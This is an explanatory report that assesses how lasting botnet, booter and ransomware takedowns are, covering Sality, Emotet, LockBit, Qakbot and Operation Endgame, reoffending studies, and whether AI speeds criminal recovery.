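CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the design that had protected Sality also made the takedown possible. Sality spread by attaching itself to other programs, so its operator could not simply send an update to every infected computer. The new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. The 2013 figures support this explanation, since an improved version that the operator had already released as a separate network had only about a tenth as many addresses as the older one.

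Sality therefore worked largely the same way for years, so defenders could study it thoroughly. Every 40 minutes, each infected computer checked whether its peers were still online. It accepted any machine that followed the protocol, without verifying its identity. CrowdStrike used these checks to remove real peers from the infected computers' peer lists and add sinkholes. It started with the computers that outsiders could reach directly, which passed messages to all the others. Computers behind firewalls lost their remaining peers when they contacted a sinkhole themselves.

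At the same time, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains from which the infected computers could have downloaded more malware. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, was working with internet providers to warn the victims.

By then the botnet had shrunk from a peak of up to a million computers to a little over 15,000, according to Europol figures in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Most of the decline therefore came before the takedown, probably in large part because people replaced old computers. CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* reports that police began working on Sality in 2017, so the final effort took about nine years.

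The authorities announced no arrests and did not name the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in the Russian region of Bashkortostan. The Record cautions in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the operator might try to rebuild. Malware that Sality had already installed keeps working until someone removes it. Rossow and colleagues warned in 2013 that such malware might help the operator regain control if it could download files on its own.

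### Emotet: changing the malware from inside

Emotet spread through spam emails and then installed other criminals' malware, including ransomware. Its operators arranged their servers in three tiers. The first tier consisted mostly of hacked websites, whose owners probably didn't know about the hack. Infected computers contacted this tier about every 15 minutes, and it relayed messages to servers that the criminals rented.

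In January 2021, police in several countries took over servers in the upper two tiers of Emotet. From these they identified about 1.6 million IP addresses of computers infected since April 2020. One police force then replaced an Emotet update on a server with its own file, which infected computers downloaded automatically. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of criminal servers with a list of police servers. The computers then contacted the police, who recorded their addresses, and received no more criminal orders.

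This did not remove any ransomware or password-stealing program that Emotet had already installed. It also took time, because a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server. By February 19, about 2,000 American computers had received the file, according to the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). The FBI had counted more than 45,000 infected computers in the country. That suggests the file reached about 4% of them in the first weeks, although the FBI counted by IP address and one computer can use several.

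German police also used the captured servers to send out a module that uninstalled Emotet on April 25. Unlike a sinkhole, this removed the malware from the computers it reached. Police had arrested two people in the January operation (HKCERT, *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*, 2021).

Emotet nevertheless returned in November, almost ten months after the takedown. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new copies of Emotet on computers it already controlled. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020. Security companies disabled 94% of its most important servers, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), yet it was the most common malware in three months of the following year.

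The police had forced the gang to start again, and the new Emotet was small at first. But they had left in place a partner that could help rebuild the botnet. Arresting two people had not been enough either, since others still had the code and the contacts. A later operation led to four more arrests, and some of those suspects had helped run Emotet, according to Eurojust. Emotet shows that a botnet can come back even after its malware is removed from victims' computers, though one case can't show how often this happens.

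### What allows police to change a private computer?

Police can redirect a botnet's traffic without touching a victim's computer. For GameOver Zeus, the government obtained civil and criminal court orders to redirect traffic and collect the IP addresses of infected machines. The Justice Department said investigators never accessed the contents of victims' computers or messages.

The Emotet file went further because it changed software on computers whose owners had committed no crime and had not given permission. An American judge normally authorises searches within one district, but infected computers may be anywhere. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since December 2016, lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country if the case involves intentional damage to computers in at least five districts, as most large botnet cases do.

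The FBI had already obtained three warrants when it asked a judge in North Carolina for another 14 days. Emotet had disabled a school district's network there for about two weeks. Legally, the police would be seizing the criminals' encryption keys and server lists. Beyond that, the warrant let them take only the technical information needed to check whether the criminals still controlled a computer. It did not let them read the victims' files.

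The FBI said it was asking for the warrant only out of caution, because foreign police had placed the file on a server abroad, but an American court might still have treated the operation as a joint one. The file also reached infected computers around the world, probably including some in countries whose courts had never considered the operation. The American warrant could not settle whether it was lawful there.

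There is a good case for such operations when the change is small and most owners don't know that criminals control their machines. The computers infected with Emotet were already downloading whatever the criminals sent, so the police file was very likely safer than leaving the malware in place. But police cannot test a file on every kind of computer, and a fault in a hospital or factory could do real harm. In 2013 Rossow and colleagues described breaking into infected computers through flaws in the malware to clean them, and noted that experts considered this unethical because of the risk of such harm. They also called for clear limits on what the authorities may do, which become more important as remote removal becomes more common. The Emotet operation carried less risk than breaking in because it used the malware's own update system.

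### When a takedown hits the wrong people

Microsoft's action against No-IP in June 2014 shows how much harm a mistake can do. No-IP, a small American company, lets people give a permanent name to an internet connection whose IP address keeps changing. Many people use it to reach a home camera or server, but criminals were also using it to control two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus.

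Microsoft sued, and a federal court in Nevada let it take over more than 20 of No-IP's domains without first hearing from No-IP. Microsoft planned to block the malicious traffic and let everything else through. Its systems could not handle the volume, and by No-IP's count about four million customer addresses stopped working. No-IP said it would have removed the criminals' addresses if Microsoft had asked. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days. In the settlement that July, it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

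A judge who hears only one side can act before criminals move their servers. This later helped Microsoft against the group that misused its AI services. In the No-IP case, it also meant that nobody who understood No-IP's systems could warn the judge about the likely damage.

Takedowns can also interfere with one another. Dark Reading reported that when Microsoft seized part of an older Zeus botnet, other researchers who had already sinkholed it lost a valuable source of information. Better coordination might have prevented both mistakes, though each additional partner makes an operation harder to keep secret.

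### What a takedown needs

Defenders first need to find the right point of control, such as a server, a domain name, an update system or the infected computers' lists of peers. In December 2013, Microsoft, the FBI and Europol acted against ZeroAccess, a botnet that earned its operators an estimated $2.7 million a month from fake clicks on advertisements. Yacin Nadji and Manos Antonakakis found that about 62% of the botnet's infrastructure was still working afterwards. The peer-to-peer network was also untouched, so the operators could use it to send new instructions to every infected computer. Microsoft had said beforehand that it did not expect to eliminate the botnet.

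The companies and countries that host these points of control also have to cooperate. For Emotet, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies, as well as authorities in over 50 countries, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. A host that ignores court orders or warns its customer can ruin such an operation.

Some newer botnets depend on services that are hard to seize. Glassworm, which CrowdStrike and its partners disrupted in May 2026, had four control channels: ordinary servers, a file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events, and a public blockchain. Google can delete a calendar event, but no single company can erase a blockchain entry. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* explains that defenders had to disrupt all four channels at once, because the operators could have used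 any remaining one to recover. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* credits cooperation from technology companies as well as police.

Finally, defenders have to predict how the software will behave. They could plan the Sality operation in detail because infected computers checked their peers in the same way every 40 minutes. ZeroAccess was less predictable. In 2013 the security company Symantec sinkholed 500,000 computers infected with it, just before the operator released an update that would have made sinkholing much harder. The operator had to write and send out that update, but an autonomous AI might change its behaviour without waiting for anyone.

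## How often do takedowns work, and for how long?

How often takedowns work depends on what counts as working. Most take the service offline on the day, which lets police announce a success, but the service may return and the people who ran it may carry on. Victims care most about whether total harm falls, and even a permanent closure may not reduce it if criminals and their customers move elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement.

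The same operation can succeed by one measure and fail by another. The 2021 takedown of Emotet removed the malware from victims' computers, yet the botnet was back within ten months. Anyone can check whether a website still loads, but to find out whether harm fell, researchers have to count attacks from many sources and estimate how many there would have been without the takedown.

### Booters seized in 2022 and 2023

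Some of the best evidence concerns booters, websites that sell flooding attacks for a few dollars a month. Vu and colleagues followed two waves of seizures. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 large booters, about half of all those then operating. On May 5, 2023, American authorities seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after losing a domain in December.

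Some of the researchers had helped police test and rank the booters beforehand, so they had unusually good data but were not fully independent. They hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites and logged 20.7 million requests to it. They used estimates from Similarweb, a web-analytics company, for traffic to other sites.

The researchers counted attacks using four sources. Two networks of honeypots, machines that pose as the badly configured servers booters exploit, recorded 14.4 million attacks over two years. NETSCOUT, a company that protects networks, supplied 32.9 million alerts from its customers. The researchers also visited 207 booters every Monday and copied the number of attacks each one advertised. A booter has a reason to exaggerate, but a sudden jump in its total would have stood out.

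Of the 48 booters in the December wave, 25 came back, in a median time of 19 hours. The other 23 never returned, so the median for all 48 would be about as long as the slowest returning site took. In May, all 11 booters came back, in a median time of 42 hours.

The operators also got faster at rebuilding. The median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours in December to two in May. For the nine booters that lost domains in both waves, the May median was one hour. The December seizures had already driven out the operators who were ready to quit, leaving the persistent ones, so the faster rebuilding doesn't necessarily mean police did a worse job in May.

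Customers were slower to return than the sites. The sites seized in December had attracted 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the seizures. Traffic to their new addresses settled at about 5,000 visits a day, even though most had kept nearly the same name. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80% to 90%, though their rounded daily figures suggest a loss closer to 75% or 80%. In May, traffic to the returned sites fell by another 70% but recovered within two weeks.

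### What happened to the number of attacks

Attacks rise and fall with the seasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Vu and colleagues used a statistical model that predicts each week's attacks from the earlier trend and the time of year, and then estimates how far the takedown shifted the total. If the model gives the takedown a coefficient β, the change in attacks is:

e^β − 1

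For one honeypot network β was −0.499, which means 39% fewer attacks than expected. The other coefficients convert in the same way.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after the December seizures | Fall estimated by the model | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| NETSCOUT, the type of attack most typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
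| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the drop as 20% to 40%. Attacks fell in all four sources, but the ranges are wide. On the Hopscotch network, the true drop could have been anything from barely noticeable to more than half.

The effect lasted about six weeks at most. By February 2023 attacks on the Hopscotch honeypots had passed their earlier level. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources. Even the December figures may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four sources showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

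Attacks could recover even though the returning sites had lost most of their visitors, because the two biggest booters survived both waves and small new ones opened. Those two had claimed more than half of all self-reported attacks. Many customers also knew of other booters, since about a quarter of the visitors to the warning page had tried more than one seized site. A few customers seem not to have noticed the seizures. One customer's software was still ordering attacks from a booter months after it was seized.

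An earlier takedown shows how much the measured effect depends on where researchers look. In December 2018 the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic records from two internet providers and an internet exchange, where networks pass data to one another. The researchers had also bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looks like.

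Many booters send small requests to other people's badly configured servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. In the 30 days after the seizure, requests passing through the exchange to one kind of server fell to 22.5% of their earlier level. But Kopp and colleagues found no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack. They concluded that the badly configured servers were still online and other attackers were using them. One seized booter soon reopened on a domain registered six months earlier, where the researchers' old login still worked.

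Vu and colleagues cite another study of the 2018 seizures, by Ben Collier and others, which used honeypots and the booters' own totals and did find fewer attacks for a few weeks. Two groups of researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same takedown reduced harm, without either making a mistake.

### What 17 interventions say about ransomware

Many ransomware groups leave a record of their attacks by naming victims who won't pay on a leak site. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024), Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues compared posts by 134 groups about 12,250 victims, up to March 4, 2024, with 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions and takedowns of leak sites.

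In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. The other 17 interventions targeted groups with active leak sites. The group continued in eight of those cases, stopped posting victims in seven, and returned under a new name in two.

| Intervention | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests alone | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Freezing cryptocurrency | 1 | 0 | 0 |
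| Free tool to unlock victims' files | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sanctions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Takedown of the leak site without arrests | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown with arrests | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Takedowns with arrests look best, but if one of the four cases had turned out differently, they would have done no better than takedowns without arrests. The overall rate, seven out of 17 (41%), is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 67%. Even this range assumes that the 17 cases are independent, but the eight in which a group continued involve only six groups, because Cl0p and LockBit each appear twice. Ukrainian activists, not the police, carried out one of the takedowns.

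A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many of the seven groups would have stopped anyway. Meurs and colleagues tested their result against a baseline of zero, as if no ransomware group ever closed by itself, but many do. They cite estimates by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that the average ransomware strain lasted 265 days in 2020 and only 70 days in 2022. If strains disappear at a steady rate and last m days on average, the share that will disappear within the next t days is:

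1 − e^(−t/m)

Over 90 days that comes to 29% with the 2020 lifespan and 72% with the 2022 lifespan. By this rough standard, a 41% success rate might be no better than chance. It might also be much better, because police tend to target groups with many victims, which probably last longer than the average strain. A fair test would compare each targeted group with a similar one that police left alone, but there are few large groups to choose from.

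Some of the groups counted as stopped may also have carried on under another name. Meurs and colleagues looked for rebrands in the first three pages of Google results, checked them against an industry map of ransomware groups and interviewed experts, but they could still have missed a group that changed its name quietly. Hive, which the authorities took down in January 2023, is hard to classify. Its operators said they had sold their code to a new group called Hunters International. Meurs and colleagues counted Hive as stopped because the two seemed to be separate groups. Counting it as a rebrand would change the totals to six stopped and three rebranded.

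Meurs and colleagues conclude that displacement was limited and that groups which continued typically had fewer victims afterwards. The second claim is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant and the periods before and after were not equally long. For example, LockBit's third version posted 1,574 victims in the roughly 20 months before its takedown in February 2024, or about 37 every two weeks. It posted 19 afterwards, but the data end about two weeks after the takedown, so its pace had roughly halved. Cl0p's count rose from 66 victims before the 2021 arrest of six people linked to it to 464 after.

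Nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts whom the researchers interviewed thought that taking down a leak site would be mainly symbolic. Meurs and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic and recommend frequent small interventions over a few large ones. That may be good advice, but 17 cases are too few to test it well.

### Why botnet studies disagree

Researchers who study botnets can sometimes check whether a takedown covered the whole network. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Beheading Hydras* (2013), did this for three Microsoft operations, using records of the domain names that customers of a large North American internet provider had looked up. Infected computers keep looking up their operators' domains, so busy malicious domains outside the operation suggest that it missed part of the botnet. The researchers calculated a ratio:

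R = median daily lookups of domains linked to the botnet's malware ÷ median daily lookups of domains in the takedown

A ratio near or below 1 means the operation covered most of the known malicious traffic. The ratio was 0.9 for the Kelihos botnet in 2011 and 1.0 for a Zeus botnet in 2012. It was almost 14 for the operation against 3322.org, a Chinese domain service that many criminals used, so Microsoft redirected only a small part of the malicious traffic.

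Kelihos had a good ratio but soon returned, possibly with help from its peer-to-peer backup. The researchers compared only about a week before and a week after each operation, which is too short to show whether a botnet returns.

Nadji and colleagues then examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. They estimated that defenders could disable 42 of them through their domain names alone, because the malware had no peer-to-peer channel and did not generate an unlimited supply of new domains. They based this forecast on how the malware behaved in a laboratory, and nobody took the 42 botnets down to see whether they stayed down.

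Operators can also react in opposite ways to similar pressure. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tracked three kinds of malware that authorities had targeted, directly or through a partner. It used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week for a year from October 2015.

Dridex, which stole banking details, grew during a sinkhole operation that lasted about 60 days. Its operators used more servers, many of them in the United States and Britain, the two countries leading the operation. They may have been acting in defiance or replacing what they had lost. Dridex shrank from March 2016, but the researchers could not tell why. Dorkbot, which spread partly through USB sticks, dipped briefly after a seizure, then continued much as before.

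Upatre installed other malware, notably the banking program Dyre. After Russian police raided the Dyre group in Moscow in November 2015, Upatre's activity fell sharply for several weeks. It later moved to new domains and a different set of servers. Ife and colleagues had little data on Dyre itself, so they could not establish whether the raid caused Upatre's decline.

Ife and colleagues also cite research by Benjamin Edwards and others on spam, which found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. Operations that included a physical seizure seemed to have the longest-lasting effects. Some takedowns moved crime from one region to another. The result for booters was also six weeks, but spam and flooding attacks are different businesses, so six weeks isn't necessarily a general rule.

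The success rates from such studies can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The booter figure, 23 of 48 (48%), counts websites that did not reopen. The ransomware figure, seven of 17 (41%), counts interventions after which a group posted no more victims under a known name. The botnet figure, 42 of 45 (93%), is a prediction.

The number of takedowns that appear successful also depends on the date of the count, since a service can stay down for months before it returns. The published cases are a biased sample, because police tend to choose prominent targets and may keep some operations secret.

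### LockBit after the police got inside

The takedown of LockBit did lasting damage to the group without ending it. LockBit rented its ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept most of the ransom. By early 2024, it was the most active ransomware group in the world.

On February 20, 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and their partners announced that they had infiltrated LockBit's systems. They had taken over its leak site, the control panel its affiliates used and 34 servers, and had obtained more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. Police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, and the authorities froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

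The NCA then used LockBit's leak site to publish information about the group. Affiliates who logged in found a message saying that police had their details. The NCA also reported finding data from victims who had paid, although LockBit had promised to delete it. As a result, affiliates could no longer assume that LockBit protected their identities, and victims had less reason to pay.

The ransomware group LockBit was back online with a new leak site within a week of its takedown in February 2024. In May the authorities named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as its leader. Britain's National Crime Agency said that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 since February and that LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73%.

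In contrast to those figures, the security company NCC Group counted 176 attacks by LockBit in May 2024 alone, more than by any other group. The NCA said LockBit was padding its new leak site with victims from before the takedown and with other groups' attacks. Both sides had a motive to shape the numbers, since LockBit wanted to look strong and the police wanted to look effective. The NCA's claim is plausible, and posts on a leak site are a poor measure of harm when the group writing them is trying to save its reputation.

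Affiliates could move to rivals, and many joined a new group called RansomHub, which became one of the busiest that year. Even so, Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell by about 35%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. It partly credited the police, but victims were also refusing more often to pay, and AlphV, another large group, had shut down after cheating an affiliate. The fall is encouraging, but nobody can say how much of it came from the action against LockBit.

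LockBit itself survived the takedown, though on a smaller scale. The database leaked in May 2025 suggested that the group still had affiliates but was earning much less than before. In September 2025, more than a year and a half after the takedown, it released a new version of its ransomware, and the security company Check Point linked it to about a dozen victims that month.

### Qakbot's return

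The takedown of Qakbot, a botnet that gave ransomware groups their first access to victims, was a clearer technical success. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide, and in August 2023 it redirected the botnet's traffic and sent infected computers a file that removed the malware. The authorities seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests.

In December 2023, less than four months after the takedown, Microsoft found a new version of Qakbot in a small email campaign aimed at the hospitality industry. The old botnet had not recovered, since its operators would have had to reinfect the cleaned computers, but they still had the code and knew how to use it. The security company Cofense also reported that email campaigns resembling Qakbot's had begun to spread two other programs, DarkGate and Pikabot. So customers who wanted access to company networks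 could get it elsewhere.

In May 2025 American prosecutors charged a Moscow resident, Rustam Gallyamov, with leading the Qakbot group and announced the seizure of more than $24 million in cryptocurrency. They alleged that after losing the botnet, he and his partners switched to other ways of breaking into companies, including flooding employees with spam and then posing as technical support. If that is true, the takedown worked very well against the botnet but did much less to stop the people behind it.

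### Operation Endgame strikes twice

Since May 2024, European and North American police have repeatedly targeted the market for malware and services that ransomware groups use to get into networks, in a campaign called Operation Endgame. The 2025 figures in this table come from a summary by the blog Hive Security, based on press reports.

| Wave | Main targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, TrickBot and others | More than 100 servers and 2,000 domains, four arrests |
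| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Qakbot, DanaBot, TrickBot and others | About 300 servers and 650 domains |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,000 servers, one arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers and 142 domains |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 servers and 257 domains |

Takedowns targeted the malware families Bumblebee and TrickBot in both 2024 and 2025, and StealC twice within five months.

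StealC malware takes passwords and other login details from infected computers, which criminals then sell. The June wave of Operation Endgame, which targeted StealC, took place between June 15 and 19, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*. Authorities froze €41 million in cryptocurrency and recovered 27 million stolen logins, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers*.

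By November someone had rebuilt StealC's network. German investigators traced it to Virtualine, a "bulletproof" hosting company (one that tolerates criminal customers). The FBI had seized Virtualine the month before, according to Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*. Police then dismantled 102 StealC servers. The rebuilding took at most five months, but it may have taken less, because the authorities did not say when the new network had started working.

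Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reported that in the November wave police also took 120 servers from CastleRAT, a tool for controlling infected computers. Gootloader, which spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites, lost 14 servers and 218 domains. The US Justice Department estimated that Gootloader, in use since 2018, had caused about $28.8 million in losses. As of early December, it is too soon to tell whether either will return.

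Martin reported that the action against StealC brought no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures, but it uncovered about 6.4 million stolen logins from more than 40,000 victims. People who learn that their passwords have leaked can change them before anyone uses them. That reduces harm even if StealC returns in a month, so the time its servers stay offline is only a partial measure of the benefit.

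Repeated seizures also force criminals to spend money and time finding new hosting and reaching their customers again, and leave them worrying about what police found on the old machines. But the figures police publish are mostly counts of servers and domains, which measure the size of an operation and give little indication of how much crime it prevented.

### Does AI make rebuilding cheaper?

AI can now do much of a programmer's work, so criminals might recover from takedowns faster than the older studies suggest. Vu and colleagues' data end in September 2023 and Ife and colleagues' in 2016, before AI could help much. Both datasets can still show which parts of rebuilding took time.

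Writing code was often not the slow part of recovering from a takedown, because operators usually keep a copy of their software. The booters that lost domains twice needed only about an hour to get a site running on a new domain, so AI can't save them much time. Dorkbot's operators used ordinary automation to replace almost all their malware files every week in 2015 and 2016.

AI could noticeably speed up a group's recovery when it needs substantially new software. LockBit released its new version 19 months after the takedown, although money, caution and internal trouble may have delayed it as much as programming did. AI could also make it easier to build software that survives the loss of a server. Nadji and colleagues were optimistic about taking down 42 of the 45 botnets they studied because the developers had not built in strong backups. If backups become easy to build, fewer botnets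 will have that weakness.

AI may help newcomers such as FunkSec more than the groups that police have recently disrupted. Even a takedown that keeps one group offline permanently can fail to reduce harm if a newcomer takes its place.

Faster rebuilding would also force police to strike more often. If they take a service down every T days and it returns after r days, the share of time it spends offline is:

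r / T

The booters taken down in May 2023 typically returned after 42 hours, and the two waves of takedowns were 142 days apart. At that rate, a booter would be offline about 1.2% of the time. To keep it offline half the time, police would have to seize it every three and a half days. If AI halved the time it took to return, they would have to seize it every 42 hours.

AI is much less useful for winning back trust. The booters had working websites again within days but lost most of their visitors. LockBit had a new leak site within a week but far fewer affiliates. Losing visitors and affiliates did more damage than losing servers, and better programming would not have prevented it.

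A rogue AI developer may have no such trust to lose. Someone who sells a dangerous agent as a service needs customers, and is vulnerable in much the same way as LockBit. But someone who runs a downloaded model alone (case C) needs neither a public website nor anyone's trust. If police seize the rented server without arresting the developer, the developer can rent another and download the model again, and may be running it the same day.

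## Do offenders return after arrest, and are others deterred?

An arrest at least stops a developer from immediately renting another server. Its longer-term effect depends largely on whether the developer starts again once free and whether the arrest deters others.

Recidivism, or returning to crime, can mean a second conviction or a new offence that goes unnoticed. It can also mean that a group comes back under a new name, as two did after the 17 ransomware interventions that Meurs and colleagues studied. Official statistics include only the repeat offences that police and courts can prove.

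Criminal records can miss a great deal of reoffending. Police arrested the American hacker Albert Gonzalez in 2003, and he became a paid informant for the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. While he helped it catch other card thieves, he was leading a group that stole tens of millions of card numbers from retailers. Agents didn't arrest him again until 2008, so a check of his record in 2007 would have suggested that he had reformed. In 2010 a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

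### Britain's prevention programme

The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) has some of the best official figures. It evaluates a programme for people who have committed computer crimes or seem likely to. Officers assess each person and arrange measures such as training, lawful competitions, or closer supervision at home and school. The agency searched police records up to September 2025 for later offences by 1,041 people referred since December 2017.

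| Later proven offence | People in the group | Offended | Rate | 95% range | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse, everyone | 1,041 | 6 | 0.58% | 0.3% to 1.3% | 1.14% |
| Any crime, everyone | 1,041 | 144 | 13.8% | 11.9% to 16.1% | 29.35% |
| Any crime, under 18 | 842 | 127 | 15.1% | 12.8% to 17.7% | 32.9% |
| Any crime, adults | 199 | 17 | 8.5% | 5.4% to 13.3% | 25.8% |

The National Crime Agency describes the rate for computer crime as about half the benchmark. But at the benchmark rate about 12 people would have reoffended instead of six, and 1.14% is within the range of uncertainty. The benchmark also does not measure reoffending. It comes from a survey in which British teenagers reported their own hacking, whether or not the police knew about it. The agency used it because it could find no reoffending rate for people who had committed computer crimes.

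The general crime benchmarks are not a fair comparison either, because they cover people whom a court or the police have already dealt with for an offence, while the programme also takes people who have never been convicted. The benchmarks also cover a single year, while the programme's figures cover almost eight years for the earliest referrals and about five months for the latest. The programme's figures also leave out the extra six months that official statistics normally allow for courts to finish a case. The agency does not claim that the programme caused the low rates.

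The evaluation is even less informative about professional criminals. Four-fifths of the group were under 18 when police referred them, and 262 were under 14. Only 56 were 25 or older. None of them had a later proven offence, but in such a small group the true rate could be as high as 6.4%. Of the 15 people with an earlier conviction or other record for fraud, six offended again. That group is also tiny, but the result fits the programme staff's view that people who hack for money need different treatment from those who hack out of curiosity.

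Undetected crime could change the picture most. If only a share d of repeat computer offenders ever end up with a proven offence, the true rate is roughly:

0.58% / d

Nobody knows what share of offenders the authorities catch, but if it is one in 20, the six known offenders represent about 120 people, or 11.5% of the group.

### The few who keep going

Website defacers, unlike most hackers, advertise what they do. They break into a site, replace its content with their own and often report the result to Zone-H, a public archive. Researchers can therefore follow people whom the police never caught. *Offending patterns of hackers in website defacements*, from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, describes a study of 66,553 defacers active between January 2010 and March 2017. In that group, 2.9% of the defacers carried out 68.5% of the defacements.

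The paper behind it, *Heterogeneity in trajectories of cybercriminals*, puts the total at 2,745,311 defacements. The most active group, about 1,930 defacers, therefore averaged roughly 970 each, while everyone else averaged 13. Most defacers carried out only one or a few defacements over a limited period. A programme could have a very low average reoffending rate and still fail to stop the small group who do most of the harm.

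The archive doesn't record arrests, one name in it may belong to a team, and a defacer who seems to have stopped may have chosen a new name. Defacement also takes little skill. Even so, NSCR sensibly concludes that prevention should concentrate on the most active offenders. This advice would work less well for rogue AI developers, because a person who publishes one dangerous model may do lasting damage even if they never offend again.

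Studies that follow convicted adults are scarce. In the 2021–22 session, the Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that it had no figures on how often people who carried out flooding attacks reoffended, and that it knew of no ongoing research on reoffending in computer crime generally.

The closest Dutch evidence is a 2013 study of 323 criminal hackers in official records, described in *Jong op het verkeerde pad* (Middeldorp, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. For 76% of the hackers, criminal activity peaked at around age 20 and then declined. About 4% (some 13 people) still had a raised risk of offending later in life. In the United States, a risk assessment of 813 people under federal supervision for computer crimes rated most as unlikely to reoffend, but this was a forecast, not a count of later crimes.

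Conviction records also contain few skilled hackers. *The Computer Misuse Act and the characteristics of convicted hackers* (Crawford and Jensen, 2021) examined 132 of the 303 people convicted under the British law between 2008 and 2018. Thirty-two had not bypassed any security, and most of these were police staff or other officials who had misused police systems. Of the other 100, only eight were highly skilled. Even a careful study of reconviction in Britain would therefore include hardly anyone comparable to the operator of a large botnet.

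### Peter Levashov's three botnets

The evidence on professionals is mostly individual histories. Peter Levashov, a Russian who sent spam under the name Peter Severa, ran at least three botnets in succession. The first, Storm, appeared in 2007 and faded the following year. The second, Waledac, lasted until Microsoft took over its domains in February 2010. The third, Kelihos, was running by the end of that year, and a new version appeared each time defenders redirected its infected computers to servers they controlled.

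Levashov's experience survived each loss. Kelihos, for instance, no longer had Storm's weakness of accepting orders from anyone.

Spanish police arrested Levashov in April 2017 while he was on holiday in Barcelona, about ten years after American prosecutors first charged him over spam. The FBI took control of Kelihos at the same time, and as far as is publicly known, it has not returned. Levashov pleaded guilty in 2018. In 2021 a judge in Connecticut sentenced him to the 33 months he had already served, far less than prosecutors wanted.

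Levashov offended repeatedly, but he had been free throughout, so his case doesn't show that punishment failed. He lost the infrastructure for Waledac and the first versions of Kelihos but kept his skills and customers. Only the last operation removed both the network and its operator, so it isn't possible to say how much of its success was due to the arrest.

### Where Conti's members went

The ransomware group Conti fell apart without a police takedown. In February 2022 it publicly backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and within days someone leaked a huge collection of its internal messages. Victims also became more reluctant to pay a group apparently tied to the Russian state, because doing so might violate sanctions. Conti shut down that May.

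Security researchers soon linked former Conti members to several other groups, including Black Basta, Royal and Karakurt. In November 2023 Elliptic, which analyses cryptocurrency payments, and the insurer Corvus reported that several million dollars in bitcoin had moved from wallets linked to Conti to others linked to Black Basta. They estimated that Black Basta had received at least $107 million in ransoms in under two years. Royal later renamed itself BlackSuit. When the authorities seized BlackSuit's sites in July 2025, researchers at Cisco were already linking some of BlackSuit's members to a newer group, Chaos.

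Some of these links are more certain than others. Money may move between two groups because they share a supplier or a freelance hacker, and similar tools don't prove that the same people are using them. But it is fairly clear that many experienced people left Conti and carried on elsewhere. Counting only group names would show that Conti had stopped but miss the members who continued.

Something similar could happen to a group that trains a powerful model from scratch (case A). If the authorities seized its chips and closed its offices without convicting anyone, its specialists could take what they had learned to another backer, though they would first have to replace the chips.

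### Offenders who went straight

In September 2018 a federal judge in Alaska sentenced the three men behind Mirai, Jha, White and Norman, to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service each. They had already spent months helping the FBI with other investigations, and White later worked for a security company. Marcus Hutchins had moved into security research before his arrest, so the arrest can't be the reason he stopped writing malware.

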